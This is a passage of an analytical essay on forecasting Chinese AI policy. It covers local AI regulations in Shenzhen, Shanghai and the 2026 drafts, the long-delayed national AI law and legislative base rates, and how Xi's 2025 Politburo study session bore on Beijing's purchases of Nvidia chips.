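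All three studies find a change around 2013, soon after Xi took power. The number of new experiments peaked at 76 that year and had nearly halved by 2020. Before 2013, a typical central policy reached about ten cities within three years. Afterwards it reached nearly three times as many, while local innovations continued to reach about five. Fang and colleagues also date the recentralisation of industrial policy to 2013. A local document written today is more likely than one from 2008 to be carrying out a central policy, and 25.68% may overstate its chance of going national.

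### The regulations of 2022 and the drafts of 2026

Shenzhen's legislators adopted their AI regulation on 30 August 2022, and Shanghai's adopted theirs on 22 September. An official explanation published with the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* (2022) calls the Shenzhen regulation the country's first special legislation for the AI industry. It also cites an October 2020 plan in which the central party and government offices told Shenzhen to take the lead in exploring new fields, including AI.

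A second wave came four years later. Zhang Shuning, Zhang Xuan and Li Xiaoling (2026) surveyed it on 17 October in *AI立法地方探路* ("Localities explore the way for AI legislation"), an article in the state magazine Outlook. Guangzhou's draft was about to have its third reading. Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had reached the first reading, and Guangdong province and Hangzhou had published drafts for comment. The city of Beijing also planned a regulation, according to GMT8 Press' *In 2026, Beijing plans to enact regulations* (2026).

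The table compares the two waves on six subjects. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model processes, and AI companies commonly charge by the token.

| Subject | Shenzhen and Shanghai, 2022 | Drafts of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Checks in advance for high-risk uses; disclosure and later control for the rest | The same model, with tiers based mainly on how a system is used |
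| Sandboxes (supervised trials of new products) | Shanghai: to explore them. Shenzhen: pilots of low-risk products that have no national or local standard | Nanjing and Hangzhou: limited trials of new technology whose risks are uncertain |
| Explaining algorithms | Shenzhen: a duty where the public interest is involved. Shanghai: encouraged | Jiangsu: a duty on request in public administration, health care, finance and justice. Hangzhou: providers assess fairness and tell users how the algorithm works and where it falls short |
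| Open source | Support for platforms and communities | Hangzhou: a full chapter, covering rewards, compliance and international exchange |
| Token-based business | Nothing | Guangdong and Hangzhou: clauses promoting it. Nanjing: encourages study of token billing |
| AI and layoffs | Nothing on layoffs. Shanghai: no discrimination when employers use AI in hiring and management | Nanjing and Hangzhou: monitoring of jobs. Hangzhou: measures against "malicious" layoffs in AI's name |

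The later drafts contain much more regulation, but a good deal of it came from the central government. Zhang Shuning and colleagues note that these drafts bring together national requirements on safety assessments, ethics review, algorithm filing and labels on AI-generated content.

The risk tiers have barely advanced. In 2022 both cities left the detailed rules for their tiers to later measures. Dong Yulan, who heads AI development at Hangzhou's planning commission, told the magazine that the city's draft leaves room to add detailed risk lists and standards later.

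### How the 2022 regulations have fared

The 2022 regulations are old enough for a first test. The next table compares eight of their governance provisions with national policy at the time and in late 2026.

| Provision | Nationally in 2022 | Nationally by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No price discrimination by algorithm | Binding rule, December 2021 | Binding |
| Filing of algorithms | Binding rule, December 2021 | Binding |
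| Explaining algorithms | A right for people affected by certain automated decisions | No detailed general duty |
| Ethics review by companies | Guidance | Binding, from spring 2026 |
| Different duties for each risk tier | A principle | Partial: expert review of listed high-risk activities |
| Sandboxes | No general scheme for AI | No general scheme for AI |
| No discrimination when employers use AI in hiring and management | Partial: protections for platform workers | No general rule |
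| Support for open source | Policy goal | Policy goal |

Two of the eight provisions were already binding national rules when the cities adopted them. Of the other six, only ethics review has since become a binding national rule of similar scope. One in six is lower than the 25.68% that Luo and colleagues found, but six cases are too few to establish a real difference, and choosing other provisions would give a different count. Four years is also shorter than the average wait of 5.73 years, so risk tiers and sandboxes may still become national rules.

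Ethics review is also weak evidence of Shenzhen's influence. The city's explanation refers to ethical norms that a national expert committee issued in 2021, and the ministries built their 2026 rules on a general scheme for reviewing the ethics of science. The ministries would probably have written the same rules if Shenzhen had done nothing.

The Shanghai clause on employers is more distinctive. It covers the use of AI to enforce discipline, assign shifts, and decide on hiring and promotion. The law firm MoFo's list of national AI laws and guidance, updated to late 2026, includes no rule on the subject. A forecast that the most distinctive clause would go national first would so far have been wrong.

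### Telling leading documents from following ones

In October 2025 Hunan province published a plan that called for assessing the risks AI poses to jobs and steering innovation towards creating them. A year later the State Council's General Office included both ideas in its national guidelines on employment. The timing suggests that Hunan's plan may have influenced the guidelines, but these two documents alone don't establish that.

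But Hunan's plan was its programme for carrying out AI Plus, as Geopolitechs reported, and the State Council had put both ideas in AI Plus two months before the plan appeared. Hunan would have published much the same text whether or not new national guidelines were coming, so the plan's likelihood ratio is close to 1.

When a local regulation cites central policy, it is useful to ask whether Beijing ordered the locality to carry out a decision or to find a solution. The citation alone is not enough to tell, because nearly all local documents have one. For example, *《杭州市促进具身智能机器人产业发展条例（草案）》起草说明* ("Drafting note to Hangzhou's draft regulation on robots with embodied AI") justifies a separate regulation on robots by citing Xi's remarks at a Politburo study session, the national government's work report and MIIT's guidance on humanoid robots. Shenzhen also cited Beijing, but in the plan it cited,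 Beijing told the city to explore a field that had no national legislation.

The reader can then cross out every clause that has an earlier national source and examine the rest. Software can do part of this work. Luo and colleagues scored how closely local documents resembled the central ones they were implementing, on a scale from 0 (no shared vocabulary) to 1 (identical). The average was 0.14, so most local governments adapted central policies heavily, but the scores roughly doubled after 2013. A high score indicates that a local document follows a central one, but a low score is weak evidence that it doesn't, since an official can express the same policy in different words.

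#### Hangzhou's clause on layoffs

Hangzhou's draft offers a quick test of this method. The city opened it for comment on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Merits & Tree (2026) in *人工智能月刊* ("AI Monthly"), and the General Office signed its national guidelines on AI and employment 81 days later. The draft's two clauses on jobs have different origins. The clause on monitoring the effects on employment resembles what AI Plus had already asked for. The clause against malicious layoffs had no equivalent in AI Plus, and it appeared three months after a court in the same city published its ruling for a dismissed worker. Dong said the employment provisions were meant to signal that technological progress must not come at workers' expense.

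The national guidelines included the inherited clause, on monitoring, and left out the original one, on dismissals. A reader who had crossed out the inherited clause and forecast from the original one would have been wrong. This is a single case over a short period, but it fits the base rates, since most local inventions do not become national rules and those that do usually take years. Crossing out inherited clauses shows which clauses could signal new national policy, but a forecaster still has to start from a probability of about one in four that any one of them will be adopted nationally.

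A local rule that comes shortly before a national one may not have influenced it. Jiangsu's "unemployment buffer period" came only a month before the national one, too soon for Beijing to have learned from a trial. Drafters in both places were more likely drawing on the same proposals, such as Liu Qingfeng's for a grace period. Jiangsu's document could still have helped a forecaster, as a sign of what officials were discussing.

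### Investment, promotion and copying

Local governments can write AI rules for reasons unrelated to national legislation, most obviously to attract investment. Merits & Tree reports that Wuhan proposed in July 2026 to subsidise the tokens that companies use when they develop and run AI agents. Five of the drafts in Outlook's survey support one-person companies, whose founders use AI in place of staff. Cities competing for start-ups would write clauses like these, or name artificial general intelligence as a goal in their plans, whatever Beijing intended.

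A forecaster should give more weight to one provincial requirement that burdens local companies than to five promises of support. Jiangsu's duty to explain algorithms, for example, could make the province less attractive to companies than its neighbours. Its officials probably had a reason to accept that risk, such as a belief that a national duty was coming or pressure from local complaints.

Ambitious Chinese mayors now have more to gain from adopting central policies early than from introducing their own. Luo and colleagues scored city leaders on how early they adopted local policies that later spread widely. Before 2013, leaders who scored one standard deviation above the average were 8.2% more likely to be promoted. After 2013 that advantage vanished, and leaders who adopted central policies early gained a similar advantage of 7.8%.

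Local leaders' personal ambitions also affect how widely a policy spreads. After the leader of the city that started a policy leaves the post, its spread to other places slows by 41.6%. Leaders who compete for the same promotions copy each other less, even when their cities are similar and could learn the most from each other. Some ideas that Beijing never adopts may have failed for these reasons rather than on their merits.

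Local governments still often copy each other's policies. SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, a Stanford summary of work by Fang and colleagues, reports that firms in "follower" cities have lower revenues, profits and productivity. Officials may therefore copy a policy without evidence that it works, so its spread is a poor sign that Beijing will judge it a success.

### What agreement among the drafts adds

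Zhang Shuning and colleagues present the similarity of the new drafts as a sign of emerging consensus. They quote the law scholar Wen Yuheng, who believes similar local rules can be a useful reference for national legislation on AI safety. The argument is reasonable, because national drafters can borrow wording that several legislatures have already debated. However, the drafters and scholars they interviewed have an interest in seeing local work as a path to national law.

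As with the dismissal rulings, the drafts count as separate evidence only if the localities wrote them independently. Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance that a binding national system of risk tiers will appear within two years, and that a local draft is 1.5 times as likely to include a clause on tiers if such a system is coming as if it is not. Finding the clause in all eight drafts would raise the forecast to 92% if they were independent, but to only 39% if they had all copied one source.

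The second figure is closer to the truth. The new drafts took their tiers from the 2022 regulations, and China's official position on AI already includes graded supervision. Nanjing, Suzhou and Wuxi are in Jiangsu, and Guangzhou is in Guangdong, so half of the eight drafts come from cities whose province is also drafting a regulation. All eight places are on or near the prosperous east coast, much like the sites in Wang and Yang's experiments.

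Central meetings produce the same kind of agreement among provinces every year. In December 2025 the party's annual economic conference called for expanding AI Plus and improving the governance of AI. The following month many provinces put AI in their work reports, as Huanqiu's *拼抢新赛道!2026年各地拓展“人工智能+”有何新动向?* (2026) ("What is new in how localities are expanding AI Plus in 2026?") describes. These reports were all evidence of one decision, which Beijing had already announced.

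Disagreement between local rules can be more informative than agreement. Jiangsu would make providers explain a decision when the person affected asks, while Hangzhou would make them tell all users how an algorithm works. This difference suggests that Beijing has not yet given localities a model to follow, so national policy on explanation is probably still undecided. If later local drafts suddenly adopted the same wording, a forecaster could reasonably suspect that national drafters had made a choice.

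Local drafts are least useful for forecasting the hardest questions. The scholars and officials in the Outlook article want national legislation to decide who is liable when AI causes harm and who owns training data and AI output. They also leave citizens' rights and cross-provincial rules to the central government. Cities can experiment with sandboxes and subsidies, but they have little power to change civil liability or copyright. Even if all eight regulations passed, forecasters might still learn almost nothing about how a national AI law would settle those questions.

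## The national AI law that forecasters expected from 2023

Observers in China and abroad began expecting a national AI law in June 2023, when the State Council listed a draft in its yearly legislative plan. Several predicted a draft by the end of that year or the next. By November 2026 the legislature had not received one, and local drafters were still waiting for the law. Some forecasters had misread one word in the plan, and others had underestimated how long bills of this kind usually take.

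### The wording from 2023 to 2026

The State Council (2023) released its legislative plan for the year on 6 June 2023. An annex, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* ("Projects in the 2023 legislative plan and the bodies drafting them"), has two lists of bills for the NPC Standing Committee. One names 17 bills that the State Council planned to submit (*ni tiqing*) and the ministry drafting each. The other names 34 bills that it was preparing to submit (*yubei tiqing*), without drafting bodies. The AI law is 25th on that list.

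The Standing Committee's five-year plan, which followed in September, did not list AI among its numbered projects. It mentioned AI only in an open-ended paragraph of topics that lawmakers would take up "at the appropriate time", in NPC Observer's translation.

The State Council's plan of 6 May 2024 repeated the 2023 wording, according to *Regulating AI in China*, a survey by the lawyers McLellan, Leung and Qu (2024). The 2025 plan dropped the draft law and referred to AI legislation only in general terms. The Standing Committee had been just as vague in March 2025, when it promised in its annual report to "intensify research" on legislation in AI and other emerging sectors, China Daily reported.

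Its report of 9 March 2026 made much the same promise. CGTN (2026) translated it as "strengthen research", and MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026) as "step up research". Anyone comparing English reports could have mistaken this difference in translation for a change of tone.

The State Council and the Standing Committee both published plans on 11 May 2026. The State Council promised that "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence will be accelerated", as translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). But the AI law was not among the 14 bills the State Council planned to submit that year or the 28 it was preparing.

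The Standing Committee was more cautious. Legal Daily's interview with two law scholars, *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) ("Put encouraging innovation and supporting development first"), quotes its plan. The "relevant parties" were to press ahead with research and drafting on AI, and the committee would arrange a review depending on circumstances. This suggests that the ministries had no finished draft in May 2026.

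The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning commission, then twice promised to speed up AI legislation. On 31 July its spokesman Jiang Yi said it would speed up the legislative process for the AI law, according to Securities Times' *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026) ("Planning commission to speed up the AI law"). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of its department for innovation and high technology, promised faster "foundational and comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) ("China to speed up foundational, comprehensive AI legislation") reported the remark the next day and noted that China still had no unified national AI law.

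At a Standing Committee session that ended on 6 November, lawmakers ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization and adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities, according to People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). None of these plans or officials gave a date for a draft AI law.

### How often listed bills reach the legislature

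The bills on the two 2023 lists fared very differently. The table tracks each bill through the Standing Committee's five-year plan, the laws adopted since, Zhao Leji's *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee* (2026), which covers 2025, and the State Council's lists for 2026.

| Stage reached | 17 bills to submit | 34 bills in preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted by 7 September 2023 | 4 | 0 |
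| Submitted by the end of 2025 | 17 | 16 |
| Passed by early June 2026 | 16 | 10 |

Within three years, 94% of the bills listed for submission had become law, compared with 29% of the 34 listed as in preparation. Sixteen of those 34 were still awaiting submission on the 2026 lists, including bills on telecommunications, insurance and the police. The AI law had not been submitted either. Another of the 34, a bill on animal and plant quarantine, appears neither on the 2026 lists nor in Zhao's report, so the number submitted may be 17 rather than 18.

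A share over several years converts to a yearly rate, if the chance of submission stays constant:

yearly rate = 1 − (1 − share submitted)^(1 / years)

Sixteen of 34 bills in about 2.57 years is a rate of 22% a year. Forecasters in 2023 could not have known this figure, but they could have found a similar one. NPC Observer's 75% review rate for Category I projects works out at 24% a year over a five-year term, and its 25% rate for Category II projects works out at about 6% a year.

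The present legislature has been quicker. GMT8 Press' *The 2026 legislative work plan* (2026) reported in May that the legislature had completed 58 of its 79 Category I projects, or 73.4%, with almost two years of the term left. If "completed" means reviewed, as in NPC Observer's count, the AI law fell behind even though the legislature was working faster than usual.

Most of the wait comes before a bill is submitted, when outsiders can see least. A bill normally goes through three readings, but the law on cross-border corruption passed 73 days after its first reading, which was on 25 August 2026 (Xinhua, *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). It had been in the five-year plan since 2023. A forecaster who waits for the first reading of the AI law may therefore get only a few months' notice.

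The "preparatory" label is a weaker sign of delay for regulations that the State Council can issue by itself. The law firm ADVANT Nctm found that the State Council had finished several regulations on the 2025 preparatory list by that December, including the detailed rules for the value-added tax law. The tax rules had a deadline, because they were to take effect on 1 January 2026.

### Scoring the forecasts

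The boldest forecasts came within days of the 2023 plan. Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) reported that the State Council would submit the draft that year. Feng (2023), in the South China Morning Post article *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023*, expected a draft to be ready for lawmakers within the year and counted the law among "more than 50 measures up for review". That number is the sum of the two lists, 17 and 34, so the article treated bills in preparation as if they were about to be submitted. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, made the same mistake.

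Two other outlets read the same plan more carefully. TechNode (2023) noted that the State Council had set no specific timeline, and Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) reported that the timing of a review and vote was unclear.

Scholars were generally more cautious than the press. *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (August 2023), a forum run by DigiChina at Stanford, collected comments on a draft by Chinese scholars. Graham Webster, its editor, wrote that the future of such an effort is uncertain even after Beijing has announced it. He cited China's privacy law, which scholars drafted in 2005 at a government office's request. The effort then stalled for years, and the law took effect only in 2021. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, expected a "likely lengthy and complicated process".

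The next month NPC Observer warned that the five-year plan's mention of AI did not mean the legislature would "definitively consider" an AI law. It said the mention still mattered because a similar paragraph in the previous plan had been followed by a fair number of bills on defence and national security, two of the topics that paragraph named.

The table scores these forecasts and Sheehan's from July 2023. The last column gives the chance of submission by the forecaster's deadline, assuming a 22% chance each year.

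| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Result by November 2026 | Chance from the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Times | June 2023 | Submission in 2023 | Wrong | 13% |
| Feng | June 2023 | Draft ready for lawmakers in 2023 | Wrong, as far as outsiders can tell | 13% |
| TechNode, Caixin | June 2023 | Submission at an unknown date | Undecided | No deadline |
| Sheehan | July 2023 | Draft in late 2023 or 2024 | Wrong | About 30% |
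| Webster and Zhou, in DigiChina | August 2023 | Uncertain outcome; long process | Right so far | No deadline |
| NPC Observer | September 2023 | Review before 2028 not certain | Right so far | No deadline |
| McLellan and colleagues | 2024 | Public draft "possibly within 2024 and 2025" | Wrong | About 30% |

None of the forecasters gave a probability. If Feng's "expected" meant 80%, the Brier score is 0.64 (lower is better), while a reader who gave 13% would have scored 0.02. McLellan and colleagues did better than "wrong" suggests, because their "possibly" might mean 50%, which would score 0.25, but the base rate would have scored 0.09. The cautious forecasts have been right, but "lengthy" has no deadline, so only a surprisingly fast law could have proved them wrong.

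The base-rate column favours the press because it is calculated as if a bill were as likely to be submitted in its first few months on the list as later. Three months after the plan appeared, the State Council had submitted none of the 34 bills, so the true chance of submission by December 2023 was probably below 13%.

### What the scholars' drafts reveal

Forecasts of the law's contents can't be scored without a text, but scholars have drafted several possible versions. The first came from a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state academy, in August 2023, and DigiChina translated it as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Its main tool was a "negative list" of AI activities that would need a government permit before development or release. Providers of foundation models, large models with many uses, would need a yearly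 social responsibility report from an independent body with mostly outside members. Other articles required people to keep control of AI through oversight and technical means.

A second version of the academy's draft and a competing proposal from other scholars appeared in early 2024. McLellan and colleagues found that both supported layered, risk-based governance, tried to balance development with security, and built on existing rules and standards. They expected both drafts to inform the official one. They also predicted that the law would cover the same subjects as the CAC's rules on algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, and would favour the industry's development.

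The official language of 2026 best fits the prediction about development. The State Council wants legislation to protect data, computing power, algorithms, intellectual property, network security and supply chains, which are mostly things AI companies need. Wang of the planning commission also mentioned safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI. Neither mentioned a permit system. Three years later, there is no support for reading the negative list as a preview of official thinking, though an unpublished draft could still contain such a list.

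The academy's group described its draft as a reference for legislative work, and its leader, Zhou Hui, held a senior post in the academy's research on internet law. The draft is therefore good evidence of which ideas influential scholars were offering to officials, but poor evidence that officials had accepted them or that a law was near. Scholars have reason to publish a draft whenever the subject is on the agenda, and Caixin reported on yet another, from Zhejiang University, in October 2026. Webster's precedent also supports this reading. Little of the 2005 privacy draft survived in the 2021 law because technology and the surrounding law had changed too much.

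### Reading the change of 2025

The draft AI law disappeared from the 2025 plan, which could have meant either that no law would come soon or that Beijing had given up on having one. The first reading was correct. No draft reached the legislature in the following 18 months, and Changhao noted in *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, an NPC Observer newsletter, that legislative committees had offered no meaningful update on the law. The second reading has looked wrong since May 2026, when the State Council revived the idea as "comprehensive legislation".

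The change in the State Council's plan was more informative than the Standing Committee's promises of research, because it removed a named bill. The State Council tends to keep unfinished bills on its lists. All 16 of the bills from 2023 that it had yet to submit appear by name in the 2026 plan, some after three years without visible progress. But a general phrase replaced the AI law, which is hard to explain as ordinary delay.

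The verbs in the Standing Committee's reports are also useful when compared within one document. In March 2026 lawmakers pledged to make a law on cross-border corruption, to advance the formulation of one on Antarctic activities, and to "strengthen research" on AI legislation. The first two were law by 6 November. Ranking the three by their verbs in March would have put them in the right order, though two successes are a small sample and the Antarctic bill had already been reviewed in 2025.

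The promises made since May 2026 are more strongly worded, but they mostly repeat one another. The justice minister, He Rong, had already promised in March to speed up research on AI legislation. The State Council's plan, the planning commission's two statements and a foreign ministry official's remark in August all came later. Ministries are expected to echo the State Council's plan, so the statements that followed it should together count as little more than one piece of evidence. Jiang's use of the words "AI law" in July was more specific than the plan. Wang's phrase in November was less specific, since it could cover several statutes, and a forecaster should not rely much on a spokesman's shorthand.

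### Why the law has not come

Part of the answer is that bills in preparation usually take years. About half of the 34 had not reached the legislature by the end of 2025. This usual pace is enough to explain why the metrology law was late, but not why the AI law was removed from the list. There are three main possible explanations for the removal.

Officials may have avoided a national law because they feared burdening the industry. Beijing had already softened its generative AI rules in July 2023, and in the Legal Daily interview Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the academy's law institute, wanted legislation to put innovation first and remove obstacles to AI's development. But that fear doesn't explain why they would avoid a law that favors companies. The planning commission, whose job includes promoting industry, is now among the law's most vocal supporters, which suggests the version it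 has in mind would help companies.

Ministries may also have disagreed over who would control AI, because the law would have to divide powers among the CAC, the planning commission, the industry ministry and others, each with its own aims. The published evidence for this is thin. The 2023 annex named no lead drafter for the AI law, but it named none for the other 33 bills in preparation either. In September 2026, the Supreme People's Court reported wide differences of opinion on copyright and training data, which a national law would also have to address. Outsiders can't tell whether a dispute stopped the draft or whether drafting never got far enough for one to arise.

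The best-supported explanation is a preference for small, targeted rules. Zhi describes a strategy of "small, fast and nimble" legislation that addresses particular problems first and leaves a unified law until conditions are ripe. Those conditions include a better understanding of how AI develops, how industries use it and how existing rules work. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), an English version of the interview, adds that a comprehensive law could suffer from "excessive generality" because AI's uses and risks differ so much between industries.

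Zhi spoke in 2026, after the law had failed to appear, so the strategy could be a flattering explanation for a delay. But there were earlier signs of it. In 2024, McLellan and colleagues described an approach of "regulation first, legislation second", though they still expected a draft by 2025. In April 2026, Wang Hongyu, a division chief in the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission, published an article favouring a tailored approach, according to MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026). The article built on a speech from 2024, when the draft law was still in the State Council's plan.

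The legislature has also added AI provisions to other laws, as this explanation would predict. Its 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law included clauses on AI, and the draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that lawmakers reviewed in August 2026 has a chapter on autonomous vehicles. A 2023 forecast that China's legislature would pass AI provisions by 2026 would have been right, but almost nobody was forecasting that.

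Not all the scholars want to wait. Dai Xin, a deputy dean of Peking University's law school, told Legal Daily that legislation should focus on a top-level framework that assigns decision-making powers and sets procedures. Such a framework could leave the details to the CAC's rules and would be easier to pass than a full code. It would also fit the planning commission's word "foundational".

At the 22% rate, the AI law would have roughly a one in five chance of reaching the legislature in 2027. The promises of speed are a reason for a somewhat higher estimate, and the law's absence from the 2026 lists is a reason for a lower one. The State Council's next yearly plan, which usually appears in May or June, should be more informative than either. If the plan again lists the AI law as a bill in preparation, the odds will change little. If it lists the law among the bills to submit and names a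 ministry as drafter, the record of the 2023 list suggests that the bill will very probably become law within three years.

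## Xi Jinping's speeches and the purchase of foreign chips

In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China should build its AI on its own chips and software. Bill Bishop, who writes the newsletter Sinocism, concluded that this was bad news for Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, even if Washington relaxed its export controls. Washington relaxed them that summer, and Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy the chips. Bishop was right about the direction, but Beijing let in some Nvidia chips in 2026, and readers could not have predicted the number from Xi's speech.

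### How a study session is staged

The Politburo holds a study session roughly every six weeks, according to the translator's notes in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation of the official summary by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. An outside expert lectures, the members discuss the subject, and Xi gives a speech. According to an anonymous writer in ChinaTalk, Party officials choose the lecturer for the two-hour session and shape the lecture to fit the leader's priorities. A professor who spoke in 2013 prepared for more than three months, and there can be up to three dress rehearsals.

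Outsiders don't see the lecture or the slides, only a summary of Xi's remarks from state media. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) noted that the English reports often contain much less than the Chinese. Even full translations can differ. Bishop's bilingual version in Sinocism includes a sentence admitting "shortcomings" in basic theory and core technologies that is missing from CSET's English translation. That sentence gives a reason for Xi's call for domestic chips a few lines later.

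The sessions rarely introduce a policy. The ChinaTalk writer sees them mainly as a way to settle and publicize a view that the leader already holds. Some do come before action, such as a July 2023 session on military governance that preceded the removal of nine generals that December. In 2021, MIIT quoted a 2019 session in its guidance on blockchain.

The long preparation helps date the thinking behind the April 2025 session. If officials began planning in January, they were probably reacting to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models had just drawn worldwide attention. Washington barred sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China only in mid-April (Tam and Tam, 2025, *Nvidia CEO visits Beijing after U.S. bars chip sales to China*). That was too late to prompt the session, though officials could still have edited the summary in response.

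### What changed between 2018 and 2025

Xi had led one earlier Politburo study session on AI, on 31 October 2018. No other subject in science and technology had received a second session, according to Trivium China's *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025). Analysts compare the summaries of the two sessions line by line for changes in fixed wording.

| Subject | October 2018 | April 2025 | New in 2025? |
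|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reliance | Core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands" | "Self-reliant" in the headline; a call to master high-end chips and foundational software | The goal is old; naming chips and software is new |
| Control over supply | No equivalent phrase | An "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software | Yes |
| Control over AI | AI should be "secure, reliable, and controllable" | The same Chinese phrase | No |
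| Risk | Analyse and prevent "potential risks" | "Unprecedented risks and challenges"; monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Yes |
| Laws and ethics | Establish and improve them | Speed up the work | Only the urgency |
| Other countries | Competition only | AI as an "international public good"; help for developing countries | Yes |

In the passage on chips, "controllable" means free of dependence on foreign suppliers, as DigiChina's *Forum* on the session explains, but in the passage on safety it means that people can keep AI under control.

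The eight specialists who wrote for the forum disagreed about how much had changed. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how consistent the message was with earlier ones, despite the arrival of generative AI. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society read the passage on chips as a direct response to American policy. None of the eight reached Bishop's conclusion that Beijing would tell companies to refuse chips that Washington allowed.

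Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took the speech's language on risk as a sign of "imminent regulatory action". Ministries published draft rules on ethics review four months later, but Chinese regulators issue AI rules in most years. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted that the leadership had never called AI risks "unprecedented" before, but they doubted that the speech would speed up the standards bodies, which already had detailed plans.

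### Bishop's forecast and his test

The day after the session, Bishop wrote that the United States and China had reached the point of no return in building separate AI systems, "no matter how much the US might pull back on export controls". Washington had just tightened its controls, so readers could test the forecast by watching how Beijing responded if Washington loosened them. Bishop also called the session "more bad news" for Nvidia. He already expected Beijing to turn away from the company, and the speech strengthened that view.

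A month later in Sinocism, he accepted that Chinese companies, and even the armed forces, would happily buy Nvidia chips in the near term because Chinese chips were worse. But he expected Xi's wishes to outweigh theirs, and called China "probably a lost cause" for Nvidia.

In August, Nvidia wanted permission to sell China a modified version of Blackwell, its best generation of chips at the time. Bishop (2025) wrote in *No Nvidia H20 China sales; AI chip capacity* that if Washington approved the chip and Chinese firms bought it in bulk, then their resistance to the H20 had been a ploy to get something better and "my take is wrong". In September, in *Nvidia and China; EU and rare earth magnets; US-China*, Bishop (2025) still thought a ploy was possible and called the outcome "binary" for Nvidia. He repeated the test in late October, according to Personal Learnings' *Sinocism*, a third-party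 digest of Bishop's newsletter.

Few China analysts say in advance what would prove them wrong. Bishop did, but his test had gaps. He set no deadline and gave no number for "in bulk", and the test depended on Washington approving one particular chip.

### What Beijing did when Washington allowed sales

Nvidia had weakened the H20 chip to comply with American export limits. In July 2025 it announced that Washington had promised it licences to sell the chip again (Fortune, 2025). President Trump then offered to allow the sales in exchange for a 15% cut, according to *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China* (Gordon, 2025). The Chinese authorities told AI companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it, according to Brookings, an American think tank.

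Nvidia reported no H20 sales to customers in China for the quarter that ended in late July, and forecast none for the next. The forecast is better evidence than the reported sales, because the quarter ended only about two weeks after Washington promised the licences. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, thought the company could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in a quarter if geopolitical problems eased. Chinese companies were still interested in Nvidia's chips. PC Gamer, citing Reuters, reported that these still performed better than Chinese ones and that firms were waiting for the modified Blackwell.

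In September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip, and cancel their orders. According to Bishop's account of the story, regulators had called in Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu, which make their own chips, and concluded that Chinese processors matched or beat the Nvidia products that Washington allowed. Bishop had forecast this action, and it came less than five months after the speech.

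His own test never took place, as far as public reports show. Trump had floated selling a Blackwell chip with its performance cut by 30% to 50%, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. But after meeting Xi in October, he said they had not discussed Blackwell sales, Fortune (2025) reported. In December he allowed exports of the H200, an older chip that was stronger than the H20 but weaker than the best Blackwell. If Beijing had been holding out for a better chip, it could now buy one.

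Beijing moved slowly on buying foreign chips. The forecast still looked right in April 2026, when Bishop reminded Sinocism's readers of it. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that Washington had been licensing more buyers, so Washington was not the obstacle.

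That summer, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, a tenth of what Washington had cleared them to buy, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. Beijing wanted them to keep their H200s outside the mainland, to help Chinese chipmakers grow. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that officials decide on each import separately.

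Nvidia's sales to China of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, then grew to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, which many readers would call a bulk purchase. But those sales were only about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. A year of sales at that rate would be about a fifth of the $50 billion that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thought China could be worth to the company in 2025.

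The licensed sales ended in November, and the timing suggests that the cause was American. Washington issued new export rules on 16 November, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) ("Nvidia stops selling H200 chips to China") reports that the next day Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned, said Nvidia would ship no more licensed Hopper products to China. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, adds that the company left Chinese data centre revenue out of its forecast. An analyst who looked only at the end of 2026 might wrongly attribute the lack of licensed sales to Xi's speech.

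#### Smuggled chips

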